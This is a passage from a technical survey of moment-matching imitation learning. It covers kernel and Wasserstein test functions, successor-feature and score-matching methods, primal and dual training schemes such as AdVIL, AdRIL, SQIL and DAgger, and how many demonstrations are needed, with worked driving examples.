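An engineer can check whether the kernel is too narrow or too wide before training by computing the MMD between two halves of the demonstrations, and between the demonstrations and a random policy. If the kernel is too narrow, the first number is about as large as the second, and if it is too wide, both are close to zero. Plotting the rewards also helps. In *Imitation from Observations with Trajectory-Level Generative Embeddings*, Qu, Li and Zhang (2026) used similarity to expert data as a reward. They found that a Gaussian kernel put the rewards of expert data in a sharp peak near 1 and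 the rewards of poor data close to it. A logarithmic function of distance, which falls off more slowly, spread the rewards out, and training became more stable.

### Imitation with a fixed kernel

*Maximum Mean Discrepancy Imitation Learning* (Kim and Pineau, 2013) brought the MMD into imitation learning to reduce the number of demonstrations and make exploration safer. *Imitation Learning via Kernel Mean Embedding* (Kim and Park, 2018) replaced GAIL's discriminator with the MMD and showed that Abbeel and Ng's method is the special case with the linear kernel φ(x)·φ(y). A polynomial kernel of degree d matches the features' moments up to order d, and with a Gaussian kernel the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are equal.

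Their method, GMMIL (generative moment matching imitation learning), runs the current policy, computes the witness at every state and action it visited, and takes one TRPO step with the witness as the cost. The discriminator has no weights to train and no learning rate to tune, and the MMD measures how well the policy imitates the expert. AdRIL, an algorithm by Swamy and colleagues, also uses a kernel witness as its cost.

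Kim and Park summed two Gaussian kernels to avoid relying on a single bandwidth that could be bad. The first kernel's σ is the median squared distance between points in the pooled expert and untrained-policy data, and the second's is the median between expert points alone. If the untrained learner in the example starts at 10 and 11, the two values of σ are 90.5 and 1. The wide kernel helps guide the learner while it is far from the expert, and the narrow one helps correct it once it is close.

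In tests on nine control tasks with the same settings, GMMIL and GAIL both came close to the expert when they had many demonstrations. With few demonstrations, GAIL got much worse on Reacher, Walker and Ant, while GMMIL did not, and the difference in performance reached 41 percent. GMMIL also needed fewer rounds of interaction with the environment on most tasks. When each batch of trajectories was used for five policy updates instead of one, GMMIL still trained stably, but GAIL made no meaningful progress on many tasks.

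The largest task had 376 observation dimensions and 17 action dimensions. Kim and Park warn that the MMD distinguishes distributions less well as the number of dimensions grows, which might cause problems with camera images. The number of kernel evaluations needed to compute the witness also grows with the square of the batch size, although the total time on a graphics processor was similar to GAIL's.

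### Learning the kernel

*Variational Adversarial Kernel Learned Imitation Learning* (Yang, Vereshchaka and colleagues, 2020) trains the kernel as well. A neural network transforms the points before the kernel compares them, and training adjusts the network to make the MMD as large as possible. The class of test functions is then the union of the unit balls of all the kernels the network can produce.

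A class this large can overfit when training reuses the same samples. Yang and colleagues therefore pass each point through an encoder that adds noise, and penalize the amount of information that the encoding keeps about the point. The encoder has to spend its limited capacity on differences that recur across many samples. Their average returns were:

| Task | Expert | Learned kernel | Fixed kernel (GMMIL) | GAIL |
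|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,502 | 2,340 | 2,099 | 2,215 |
| Ant | 2,434 | 2,349 | 2,127 | 1,780 |
| Walker2D | 972 | 735 | 706 | 477 |
| Humanoid | 232 | 199 | 95 | 79 |
| Humanoid Flagrun | 281 | 263 | 112 | 34 |

The learned kernel helped most on the two humanoid tasks. Kim and Park had reported near-expert results for a fixed kernel on a humanoid with a different reward scale, so it is unclear how often a fixed kernel does this much worse than a learned one.

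Yang and colleagues also trained policies to imitate a controller of city traffic with 101 state variables and 200 action variables. The policy trained with the learned kernel earned 88 percent of the expert's reward, and the GAIL policy earned 63 percent. But the learned-kernel policy did not match all of the expert's moments. After working hours, the expert had about 50 vehicles at home, the GAIL policy had 60, and the learned-kernel policy had only 10. The GAIL policy would rank higher under a reward for getting people home in the evening.

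In principle, learning the kernel strengthens the guarantee, because a small maximum over all the kernels bounds the gap for every reward in any of their unit balls. But training may not find the maximizing kernel, and a better one might reveal a larger gap. Yang and colleagues prove that their measure goes to zero exactly when the distributions of the encodings converge. This result doesn't cover rewards that depend on differences the encoder removes.

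### Functions with a limited slope

The Wasserstein distance uses test functions that change by at most 1 per unit of distance between points. If the true reward changes by at most L per unit, the imitation gap is at most L · T times the Wasserstein distance. The engineer doesn't need to choose a bandwidth but does have to decide how to measure distance, for example how many degrees of steering count as much as one meter.

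By a theorem of Kantorovich and Rubinstein, the same distance is the answer to a transport problem. If the learner's points are piles of sand to be moved onto the driver's points, the distance is the smallest average distance the sand can travel. When the driver's points are 0 and 1 and the learner's are −1 and 2, the best plan moves −1 to 0 and 2 to 1, so the distance is 1.

Any single test function gives a lower bound on the distance, so a poor one can make the learner look better than it is. For example, f(x) = −x has the same average for both sets of points, which gives a distance of 0. The best function, f(x) = −|x − 0.5|, has averages of −0.5 and −1.5, which gives the correct distance of 1. Any transport plan gives an upper bound instead. A poor plan that moves −1 to 1 and 2 to 0 gives a distance of 2, which is too high but doesn't make the learner look better than it is.

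*Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) uses the first form. It trains a discriminator on pairs of successive states and adds a penalty on its gradient. The penalty encourages a slope of at most 1 but does not guarantee it, so the measured gap can be larger or smaller than the true distance.

*Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning* (2021), by Dadashi and colleagues, minimizes the transport form of the Wasserstein distance, as Wu, Chen and colleagues explain in *Diffusing States and Matching Scores* (2024). It minimizes the same objective over both the policy and the transport plan, so there is no inner game with an opponent to train.

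*Align Your Intents* (2024) computes rewards from the optimal transport plan between one learner trajectory and one expert trajectory. Each learner state's reward is minus its share of the transport cost. The total reward is the same for every optimal plan, but the individual rewards may differ. If the learner visits positions 2 and 3 and the expert visits 0 and 1, moving 2 to 0 and 3 to 1 costs as much as moving 2 to 1 and 3 to 0. The first plan gives both learner positions a reward of −1, while the second gives them −0.5 and −1.5.

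*Align Your Intents* also learns the distance itself from the time it takes to get from one state to another. Two positions on opposite sides of a barrier are close in meters, but traveling between them may take minutes. With a learned distance, the guarantee holds only if the true reward changes gradually with that distance. States that the learned map sends to the same point must therefore have the same reward. *Noise-Guided Transport for Imitation Learning* (2025) cites bounds on the accuracy of Wasserstein distances estimated from samples, and these bounds depend on the number of dimensions.

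### Matching successor features

In *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching*, Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues (2024) return to weighted features but learn the features during training. Their method, SFM, uses successor features ψ^π(s, a). These are the expected totals of the features from the current step on if the learner takes action a in state s and then follows π. For any reward weights w, the action-value is w·ψ^π(s, a).

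This lets SFM recompute action values when the worst test function changes after every update. The earlier car averages (6, 3) for lane-keeping and close following, and the driver averages (8, 1), so the worst weights point along the difference, (2, −2). If the successor features in some state are (5, 1) for staying in the lane and (3, 0) for leaving it, staying scores 8 and leaving scores 6. If the car then improves to (8, 3), the difference becomes (0, −2), and the scores change to −2 and 0. An ordinary value network would have to learn these new values from experience. SFM multiplies the same successor features by the new weights, then keeps adjusting the features as the policy changes.

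Each update has the following steps:

1. Drive with the current policy and store the transitions.
2. Average the feature totals of the demonstrations, and estimate the learner's totals from the stored transitions. The estimate relies on the same cancellation of successive terms as ValueDICE, so data from older policies can be used.
3. Take the difference between the two vectors as w.
4. Change the policy in the direction that increases w·ψ.
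5. Update the features.

If the features depend only on the state, the demonstrations do not need recorded actions.

Jain and colleagues compared six ways to learn the features on ten simulated control tasks, with one demonstration per task. A perfect score is about 1,000.

| Features | What the network learns to do | Average over ten tasks | Quadruped Walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward dynamics | Predict the next state | 810 | 760 |
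| Adversarial | Separate the learner's states from the expert's | 731 | 849 |
| Autoencoder | Reconstruct the state | 707 | 490 |
| Inverse dynamics | Predict the action between two states | 555 | 129 |
| Random | Nothing | 553 | 403 |
| Hilbert | Estimate the number of steps between two states | 534 | 166 |

With forward-dynamics features, SFM beat the other methods by 16 percent on average and had the highest return on six of the ten tasks. Adversarial methods did better on the other four. On Cheetah Run, for instance, SFM scored 649, while a baseline that Jain and colleagues label moment matching scored 782. That baseline used the Jensen–Shannon divergence instead of an IPM, so the experiment does not compare SFM with an adversarial search over the same kind of moments.

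The advantage grew when all methods used TD3, a weaker reinforcement learning algorithm. On Quadruped Run, SFM rose from 672 to 706, while the same baseline fell from 434 to 107. Wu and colleagues describe SFM as limited to deterministic policies, but Jain and colleagues report a version with stochastic policies that did about as well on most tasks.

The bound for a fixed class still applies to the features in use at the end of training if the true reward is a weighted sum of them, or close to one. Jain and colleagues say that nobody can generally ensure this without privileged information. They suggest that features rich enough to distinguish many behaviors will also represent the reward, and cite their results as support. The results in the table vary widely with the features, but they do not show whether poor results come from features that cannot represent the reward or from features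 that are hard to learn.

An engineer who knows the reward for a similar task can test the features by fitting a weighted sum of them to that reward. The largest remaining error is an estimate of δ. When the behavior is text, the features can come from a language model.

SFM also uses the mismatch in successor features to decide which version of the policy to keep, since it has no reward signal. This mismatch is less reliable than the MMD of a fixed kernel because it can fall when the features change, even if the policy hasn't improved.

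### Replacing the discriminator with score matching

Wu and colleagues replace the discriminator with two diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from data. Their method, SMILING, adds random noise to the expert's states and trains a network by ordinary regression to predict the noise from the noisy states. The best prediction determines the score of the noisy distribution, which is the gradient of its log-probability and points toward more likely states. SMILING trains a second network the same way on the states from all the learner's earlier policies.

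The cost of a state is the expert network's squared error on it minus the learner network's squared error. A state has a high cost if the learner network denoises it well and the expert network does not. The subtraction is necessary because even a perfect network makes some error when predicting random noise, and the learner network's error estimates that amount.

The resulting objective is the squared difference between the two scores, averaged over noise levels. Suppose the driver's and the learner's positions both follow normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means m apart. At noise level u, the scores differ by m·e^(−u) at every position. The objective therefore grows with the square of m and never levels off, unlike the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

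In this example a linear network can represent both scores exactly, even if the standard deviations differ. When they do differ, the best classifier needs a quadratic function. Wu and colleagues tested the effect on a running task by removing the nonlinear parts of both networks. DAC, a version of GAIL with off-policy reinforcement learning, performed much worse, while SMILING stayed more effective.

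In the main experiments, both methods used the same reinforcement learning algorithm, networks of the same size and five expert episodes without actions. SMILING beat all the baselines on five of six tasks, which included making a humanoid crawl and walk between poles. No method reached the expert's level on the sitting task. On the running task, DAC learned faster at first but became unstable after 2 million steps.

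Wu and colleagues call the approach non-adversarial, but they also write it as a two-player game in which the second player chooses the learner network. Unlike in GAIL, this player solves a regression problem, which is easier than an open-ended search for a discriminator.

The guarantee no longer depends on a class of rewards. If the score difference is small, so is the total variation distance, which limits the gap for every bounded reward. For a total training error e, the gap is at most of order √(v·e) + eT, ignoring logarithms, where v is the smaller of the variances of the expert's and the learner's total cost. Since v is at most of order T², the bound grows at most linearly in T.

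The assumptions now concern the networks. The theorem requires that the network class contain the exact score of every policy, that these scores have a finite slope, and that training come close to the best prediction. The learner's policy class need not contain the expert, but leaving the expert out adds an extra term in e. These conditions don't require knowledge of the reward, but they are hard to check on a real robot.

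### Distances between trajectory segments

Qu and colleagues work with still less. Their learner has one expert episode without actions and a large set of recordings of mixed quality, and it cannot drive at all. Their method, TGE, trains a diffusion model on 32-step segments of the mixed recordings and uses the model's internal representation as features. The reward for a state depends on the distances d from its segment to the ten nearest expert segments:

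r = − average of log(1 + d)

An offline reinforcement learning algorithm then trains a policy on the recordings with these rewards.

TGE performed best relative to other methods when the recordings contained no expert trajectories. On the Ant task, it scored 124, against 100 for the next-best method and 131 for the expert. The same algorithm scored 93 when every step had the same reward and 114 when the distances came from raw states, so the learned features account for only part of the improvement over the constant reward. On HalfCheetah with the same kind of data, TGE scored 48, against 43 for the constant reward and 89 for the expert.

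On a door-opening task with recordings from a cloned policy, TGE scored 11, while an earlier method scored 101. Qu and colleagues suggest that the features may reflect the phase of the task more than its success. A failed attempt to turn the handle may look more like a successful attempt at the same moment than like an open door. With human recordings, TGE scored 101, but 58 without an extra rule that made the policy copy high-reward actions more closely.

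The guarantee of a fixed class does not carry over to TGE, even with better features, because Qu and colleagues derive the reward from the cross-entropy between the learner's and the expert's distributions. A learner minimizes this cross-entropy by staying where the expert's distribution is densest, which usually does not make the two distributions match.

In the one-dimensional example, a car that always stays at position 0 is at distance zero from the driver's nearest point, so a nearest-neighbor reward cannot improve on this behavior. The kernel witness also subtracts similarity to the learner's positions. With σ = 1, it is −0.32 at position 0 and 0.32 at position 1, which moves the car toward the position it never visits.

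## Training the policy against the test function

Matching moments means finding a policy π whose worst payoff, the maximum of U(π, f) over the test functions, is close to zero. Nobody can compute that maximum for every possible policy, so training proceeds in rounds. One player updates the policy, the other updates the test function, and the result depends on how large each player's updates are.

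### Best responses and gradual changes

The driver in the earlier example passes a tree on the left in 80 percent of trips. Let p be the learner's probability of going left, and let each test function put a weight w between −1 and 1 on going left. The payoff is then w(0.8 − p), which the policy player tries to minimize and the test-function player tries to maximize.

A best response is the best choice against the other player's current one. If both players always make best responses, training never settles. When p is below 0.8, the best weight is 1, and the best policy against that weight always goes left. The best weight against that policy is −1, which makes it best to always go right. The policy therefore keeps switching between p = 1 and p = 0 and never reaches p = 0.8.

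The remedy is to let one player best-respond while the other changes gradually. The policy changes gradually in the primal scheme, and the test function does in the dual scheme. The table shows seven rounds of each scheme. The primal policy moves by 0.08 per round in the direction that w rewards, and the dual weight moves by 0.1 times the mismatch 0.8 − p.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
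| Primal: p | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Primal: w | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Dual: w | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Dual: p | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The primal policy ends up going left close to 80 percent of the time, and smaller steps would bring it closer to that figure. Within each round, the dual policy always goes left or always goes right, and it goes left in four of every five rounds.

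The gradual player needs a no-regret algorithm. A player's regret after K rounds is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single choice in hindsight. An algorithm has no regret if the average regret per round approaches zero as K grows, whatever the other player does. For the policy player, the loss is the payoff, so an average regret of at most δ means

(1/K) Σ U(π_k, f_k) − min over π of (1/K) Σ U(π, f_k) ≤ δ

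The losses in the primal rows of the table add up to 0.82. Always going left would have totaled −0.6 against the same weights, so the regret is 1.42, or about 0.20 per round.

Like online gradient descent, follow the regularized leader is a no-regret algorithm. It picks the choice that minimizes the total loss so far plus a penalty that prevents abrupt changes. In a 2023 paper, Swamy and colleagues apply it to reward moments by training the policy on the average of all the test functions so far. The hundredth function has a weight of 1 percent in that average, so the policy changes slowly. In the dual scheme, the policy trains on the latest function alone. Both schemes require solving a full reinforcement learning problem in each round, which can take a lot of computation.

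### From small regret to a small matching error

Swamy and colleagues prove in their 2021 paper that both schemes find a good policy. For the primal scheme, the argument starts from the fact that the expert's own policy has a payoff of zero against every test function. The minimum in the regret formula is therefore at most zero, and the average payoff is at most δ. At least one round has a payoff no higher than the average. Since f_k is a best response to π_k, the payoff in that round is also the worst that its policy can get:

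min over k of [ max over f of U(π_k, f) ] ≤ δ

The engineer keeps the policy from the round with the lowest payoff, and that policy's imitation gap is at most Tδ. In the table, the average payoff is 0.12, below the average regret of 0.20, and the lowest payoff is 0.02.

In the dual scheme, every policy is a best response, so its payoff against the current function is never above zero. The test-function player has no regret, so no fixed function can do much better than this on average:

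max over f of (1/K) Σ U(π_k, f) ≤ δ

With reward moments, this average is the payoff of a mixture that draws one of the K policies at random before each trip and follows it to the end. The guarantee doesn't cover any single policy. In the dual rows of the table, each policy misses the driver's 80 percent by 20 or 80 percentage points, but the mixture over five rounds matches it exactly.

Zhou and colleagues return a mixture, which is a valid solution, but using it requires storing many policies, some of them bad, and choosing at random which one to run.

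### Why the dual scheme needs entropy

Rewarding randomness with an entropy bonus of strength α lets the dual scheme return a single policy. The best response then goes left with probability 1/(1 + e^(−w/α)), which rises smoothly with w instead of jumping when w changes sign. If α is 0.1, w settles at 0.139 and the policy goes left in 80 percent of trips.

The bonus can be too large or too small. If α is 1, the learner goes left in only 73 percent of trips, as in the earlier example where w could be at most 1. If α is 0.005, the policy reacts so sharply to w that steps of the same size overshoot, and the learner starts switching sides again. Smaller steps would fix this but take more rounds.

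Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that with any positive bonus, the search for the reward is a convex problem. The gradient is the difference in moments between learner and expert, so the dual scheme is ordinary gradient descent. Choosing the reward that makes the recorded actions most likely is an equivalent problem in a deterministic environment, but in a random one it is no longer convex when the data are finite.

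Swamy and colleagues bound the worst payoff of the single policy by

2Q √(2δ′/α) + αT (ln|A| + ln|S|)

where δ′ is the error in solving the game with the bonus, Q is the range of the action-values, and |A| and |S| are the numbers of actions and states. The first term punishes a small α and the second a large one. To get the total down to δ, they make each term δ/2, which requires a δ′ proportional to δ³. Halving the final error therefore requires solving the game with the bonus eight times more accurately. The number of rounds still grows only polynomially with 1/δ and T. They note that practical algorithms are rather sensitive to α, and hope that the formula gives rough guidance.

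Zhou and colleagues also penalize the squared size of the reward, which makes both players' problems curved. The part of their error bound that depends on interaction shrinks like 1/K over K episodes, instead of the usual 1/√K. Ignoring constants, this term is 0.0001 after 10,000 episodes instead of 0.01. However, the bound applies to the game with both penalties, so a small error there can still leave a mismatch in the original game.

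### Primal and dual methods

Swamy and colleagues sort earlier methods, and three new ones of their own, by the kind of moment and the scheme:

| Moments | Primal | Dual |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | GAIL, Syed and Schapire's method | Abbeel and Ng's method, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, SQIL, AdRIL |
| Off-policy values | ValueDICE, AdVIL | None |
| On-policy values | DAgger, FAIL with expert corrections, DAeQuIL | None |

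The distinction between primal and dual methods is less sharp with neural networks, because both players take small gradient steps and neither responds fully to the other. The classification then depends on which player learns faster. In AdVIL, the test function's learning rate is 100 times the policy's, so the method is primal. GAIL also counts as primal, but it is closer to a dual method at the very low discriminator learning rates that Orsini and colleagues tried.

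### AdVIL and ValueDICE: demonstrations only

AdVIL (adversarial value-moment imitation learning) matches off-policy value moments. Each update has three steps:

1. Draw a batch of recorded states and actions, and compute L, the average of f(s, a) − f(s, π).
2. Change the test function f slightly to increase L.
3. Change the policy π slightly to reduce L.

In their experiments, Swamy and colleagues also penalized the slope of f and added a squared-error term to the policy's loss, so AdVIL in practice includes some cloning.

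ValueDICE trains a similar function on the same data. Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson (2019) derived its objective from the Kullback–Leibler divergence in *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching*, so the objective contains the logarithm of an average of e^x, where x depends on the value function. Small batches give a biased estimate of this term's gradient. Suppose e^x is 1 for half of the samples and 9 for the other half. The correct gradient gives the two halves weights of 0.1 and 0.9. With one sample per batch, the average weights are 0.5 and 0.5, and with two they are 0.3 and 0.7. AdVIL's payoff is a plain average, so its gradient estimate is unbiased for any batch size.

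Kostrikov and colleagues knew about the bias and found that ValueDICE performed well anyway. Sun, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) object in *SoftDICE for Imitation Learning* that ValueDICE also mixes in the learner's own past data when demonstrations are scarce, which changes the distributions it matches. *Deterministic and Discriminative Imitation (D2-Imitation)* (2021) tested ValueDICE on demonstrations from several reinforcement learning algorithms and found that its success depended on which algorithm had produced them. ValueDICE needs no separate reinforcement learning step because it learns the action-values directly, but Arenz and Neumann (2020) point out in *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* that it still has to solve a two-player game.

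Without a simulator, neither method can learn about states outside the recordings. If f may take any value at each recorded state and action, the payoff is zero only for a policy that repeats the recorded actions, which is what cloning produces. *Rethinking ValueDice* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2022) similarly proves that cloning is the only optimal solution for a learner that has one recorded trajectory and minimizes the total absolute difference between occupancy measures.

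They also looked at why ValueDICE had beaten cloning in experiments with a single demonstration. Cloning did well early in training and then overfitted. With a little weight decay, which keeps the network's weights small, cloning did as well as ValueDICE. ValueDICE had its own regularizer and did poorly without it.

AdVIL can improve on cloning when the policy cannot copy every action, because it can give more weight to more harmful errors. In the earlier example of the road and the ditch, an early swerve does more harm than a late one, but cloning weights them equally. The recordings never show what happens after a swerve, though, so the engineer has to supply this information through the choice of test functions.

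### AdRIL and SQIL: a simulator

AdRIL (adversarial reward-moment imitation learning) matches reward moments with the dual scheme. It repeats three steps:

1. Train the policy for a while by reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus, using f as the reward.
2. Drive with the policy and add the new trips to a store of all the learner's past trips.
3. Set f at each point to its average similarity to the driver's points, minus its average similarity to the stored points.

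The function f in step 3 is the kernel witness, computed against all of the learner's past trips instead of only the latest ones, so the reward changes gradually. With a kernel, the gradient of the payoff with respect to f is the difference in similarity for the latest trips. The sum of these gradients over all rounds is proportional to the difference for the whole store of past trips. Rebuilding f from the store therefore has the same effect as taking a gradient step in every round, and there is no discriminator network to train.

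Soft Q imitation learning (SQIL; Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2019) is simpler still. It gives every recorded expert step a reward of 1 and every learner step a reward of 0, then runs ordinary reinforcement learning on batches with equal amounts of both. In the paper's tests on games and simulated robots, SQIL beat cloning and was competitive with GAIL.

Swamy and colleagues describe SQIL as a degenerate case of AdRIL that never updates its test function. Suppose AdRIL's kernel counts only exact matches and no state ever occurs twice. Its reward is then 1 at the expert's points, a negative number proportional to 1/k at the learner's points after k rounds, and 0 everywhere else. Replacing the negative number with 0 gives SQIL. Without updates, the test-function player no longer has a no-regret algorithm, so the guarantee no longer holds.

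The fixed reward becomes a problem as the learner improves. The learner's good driving enters the data with a reward of 0, so the average reward for acting like the expert falls from 1 toward ½. Reddy and colleagues found that this did no harm if they stopped training when the action-value network's error reached its minimum.

### DAeQuIL and DAgger: an expert who answers questions

DAgger starts by training a policy to imitate the expert's trajectories, then retrains it in every round on all the data so far, including the expert's corrections. Ross and colleagues recognized this as follow the leader, a known online learning algorithm, because each new policy has the lowest total loss over all past rounds. Follow the leader is no-regret if the loss is strongly convex, meaning that the loss curves upward in every direction at or above some minimum rate.

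With unlimited trips in each round, on the order of HT rounds (ignoring logarithms) are enough for one of the policies to have an imitation gap of at most εHT plus a constant, where ε is the average error of the best single policy on the states from all rounds. The expert can also choose the actions at some steps in early rounds, so that a poor policy doesn't fill the data with irrelevant states. In the experiments of Ross and colleagues, doing this only in the first round often worked best.

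DAgger's loss stays the same throughout training. DAeQuIL (DAgger-esque Qu-moment imitation learning) looks for a new test function in every round:

1. Drive with the current policy, and ask the expert for the right action in each state.
2. Find the test function f_k that best separates the learner's actions from the expert's in those states.
3. Retrain the policy to reduce the mismatch on every past f_k, each in the states of its own round. A cloning loss and a regularizer are also part of the objective.

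In step 3, DAeQuIL reuses the old states, even though the states in the on-policy value game depend on the policy. An exact method would have to drive again after every gradient step. The guarantee still holds if the policy class contains the expert. Otherwise, the class must contain a policy that nearly matches the expert's moments in the states visited by each of the other policies in the class. The exact game requires this match only in the states the policy itself visits.

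### The 2021 experiments

Swamy and colleagues tested AdVIL and AdRIL on two robots in the PyBullet simulator, the two-legged HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant. They trained each method five times and averaged each policy's reward over ten episodes. Methods that trained without the simulator used 5 to 25 demonstrations and up to 500,000 updates. Methods that trained with it used 500,000 simulator steps, with 5 demonstrations on HalfCheetah and 20 on Ant.

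| Task | Expert's reward | Cloning, 25 demonstrations | AdVIL updates | ValueDICE updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,154 | 2,083 | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| Ant | 2,585 | 2,526 | 100,000 | 500,000 |

AdVIL performed about as well as ValueDICE and cloning in most cases, using a fifth to a tenth as many updates as ValueDICE. AdRIL did better than GAIL on both robots and did not suddenly collapse as SQIL did. On HalfCheetah, AdRIL also learned a good policy from far fewer demonstrations than cloning needed.

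Cloning reached 97 and 98 percent of the expert's reward, so these tasks are a weak test of compounding error. Li and colleagues criticize the similar MuJoCo locomotion benchmarks for the same reason. The robots move almost deterministically and always start in nearly the same position, so a cloned policy can replay a recorded run. Li and colleagues cite a proof that the gap between the cloned policy and the expert grows in proportion to T, rather than T², in deterministic tasks.

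Cloning had looked much worse in earlier papers, including Ho and Ermon's comparison with GAIL. According to Li and colleagues, those papers kept only scattered steps from each demonstration, which left out many of the states the robot would pass through. When Li and colleagues thinned the demonstrations in this way, ValueDICE failed even with a simulator, while an off-policy version of GAIL still worked. They suspect that ValueDICE failed because it lacks a target network, a slowly changing copy of the value network that stabilizes training.

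The test of DAeQuIL used a simulated drone in a forest, and the score was how far the drone flew. The expert swerved around trees, sometimes to the left and sometimes to the right. DAgger minimized the squared error between the drone's heading and the expert's. As in the earlier car example, this averaged the left and right turns, and the drone flew into the first tree it met. The expert's corrections didn't help, because they were also a mix of left and right turns.

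Swamy and colleagues gave DAeQuIL two moments: a warning that a tree was directly ahead, and the absolute change in heading. If the expert always turns 30 degrees to avoid a tree, the average absolute change is 30 degrees whenever the warning is on. A policy that flies straight has an average of 0, while one that turns 30 degrees to either side matches the expert. DAeQuIL got much further into the forest.

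This was a toy task with one forest layout, and only DAeQuIL received hints about what mattered. The result therefore supports choosing good test functions more than it supports the algorithm. In a second test, the policy had to land a rocket without seeing the positions of its legs. Cloning alone nearly solves the standard version of this task, and DAgger and DAeQuIL did about equally well.

### Signs of failure

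AdVIL's policy can collapse if training runs too long. An engineer can spot this without running the policy, because the policy's loss suddenly fluctuates widely after a long, steady decline. Small learning rates, large batches and regularization of both players made training more stable.

AdRIL is sensitive to how often it rebuilds the reward. Swamy and colleagues tried intervals from 1,250 to 50,000 simulator steps and found that the shortest gave the most stable updates. Over 500,000 steps, the shortest interval produces 400 rewards and the longest produces 10. The dual scheme assumes that the policy responds fully to each reward, but 1,250 steps are hardly enough for that, so the theory does not predict the best interval. Drawing half of each batch from the demonstrations, as SQIL does, made AdRIL more stable on Ant but can badly slow learning in other environments.

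The averaged action that steered the drone into a tree is harder to notice during training. The squared error levels off above zero, which could also mean that the expert's actions are just noisy. To tell averaging from noise, an engineer can plot the expert's actions in similar states. If they form two clusters and the learner's action falls between them, the loss or the policy class has to change, because more training or corrections won't help.

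### Choosing a stopping point without the reward

The proof for the primal scheme suggests keeping the policy with the lowest worst-case payoff. This doesn't require knowing the true reward, but it assumes that each f_k is a best response. In practice, the discriminator may be weak in some rounds, which makes the policies from those rounds look better than they are.

A fairer comparison is to save the policies and test functions from many rounds and test every policy against every function on held-out demonstrations. Suppose policy A has a mismatch of 0.05 on its own test function but 0.30 on an older one, while policy B has 0.10 on both. A looks better on the payoffs recorded during training, but B has the smaller worst-case mismatch. With reward moments, this comparison requires running each saved policy in the simulator.

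DAgger trains a sequence of policies and returns the one that does best on validation data. Ross and colleagues note that a policy drawn at random from the sequence has the same guarantee, although some policies in the sequence may be much worse than others.

Researchers usually evaluate a policy trained only on demonstrations by its average error on held-out recordings. *RACE* (Kim, Nah and Lee, 2026) identifies two problems with this measure. It penalizes small deviations that the robot could easily correct, and it gives full weight to predictions late in a recording even if the robot would have failed by then.

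Their score, RACE, compares each predicted action with the recorded one, allowing a tolerance based on how much the recorded actions differ in similar states. The tolerance is tight for placing an object and looser for moving through open space. A prediction within the tolerance scores 1, and larger deviations score less. For each step, RACE multiplies the scores from the start of the recording up to that step, and then it averages the products. Suppose a recording has four steps and the policy scores 0.2 at one of them and 1 at the rest. If the bad step comes first, all four products are 0.2 and so is the average. If it comes last, the products are 1, 1, 1 and 0.2, and the average is 0.8.

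Kim and colleagues used RACE to rank 12 saved versions of a policy in each training run on eight simulated manipulation tasks. The table gives the rank correlation with the actual success rate, where 1 means a perfect ranking:

| Measure | Held-out demonstrations | Successful policy runs |
|---|---|---|
| RACE | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Training loss on held-out data | 0.52 | −0.10 |
| Squared action error | −0.22 | −0.06 |

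With held-out demonstrations, RACE ranked the best version among its top five in 95 percent of cases but first in only 44 percent. An engineer can therefore use it to narrow 12 candidates to five, but still has to try those five on the robot.

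## How many demonstrations are needed

The bounds so far use the driver's true averages, but an engineer can only estimate these from N recordings. If the driver passes a tree on the left in 80 percent of trips, the share in 100 recordings is typically off by about 4 percentage points, and in 400 recordings by about 2. This is statistical error, and only more recordings, or better use of them, can reduce it. Optimization error is the mismatch that remains between the learner's averages and the estimated ones when training stops.

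Both errors add to the imitation gap. Let Ê(f) be the learner's estimate of the driver's expected total for the test function f. If F contains the true reward and the negative of each of its functions, and the policy class contains the driver's policy, then

J(π_E) − J(π) ≤ 2 · max over f in F of | J(π_E, f) − Ê(f) | + optimization error

The statistical error counts twice, because the estimate for the true reward may be wrong and because the learner may accept any policy that matches the estimates as well as the driver's policy would.

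The papers discussed here mostly use rewards between 0 and 1 per step, so the largest possible gap is T.

### An action the driver never took

Training harder on noisy averages can make a policy worse. *Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation* (Swamy, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2022) constructs a two-state task where this happens. Here is a driving version with 100 steps and 400 recorded trips.

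The car starts on a main road in 95 percent of trips and on a side street in the other 5 percent. The driver follows the signs from either start, and they lead to an open highway or into a traffic jam with equal probability. The side street also has a shortcut that always leads into the jam, and the driver never takes it. The car stays where it is from step 2 until the end, and each of those steps gives a reward of 1 if the car is on the highway.

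Suppose 20 of the 400 recorded trips start on the side street, as expected, but 210 end in the jam instead of the expected 200. An excess of ten or more occurs in about one sample in six. The jam rate in the recordings is then 52.5 percent, but a learner that copies the driver is in the jam on only 50 percent of its trips. A learner that takes the shortcut whenever it starts on the side street is in the jam on 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 = 52.5 percent of its trips, which matches the recordings exactly.

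| | Copies the driver | Takes the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatch at step 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Total mismatch at steps 2 to 100 | 4.95 | 0 |
| Expected reward | 49.5 | 47.0 |

The mismatch is the sum of the absolute differences between the learner's occupancy measure and the recorded one, which equals the worst-case difference over all test functions with values between −1 and 1. A learner that minimizes it takes the shortcut and loses about 2.5 units of reward. The recordings include 20 trips in which the driver left the side street by following the signs. Cloning copies that choice and has no imitation gap.

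Swamy and colleagues prove that this can happen at any sample size. They give the side street a probability of 1/√N, the same order as the random error in the recorded share. With some fixed probability, the learner then takes the shortcut and loses about T/(2√N).

### Rates for tasks with few states

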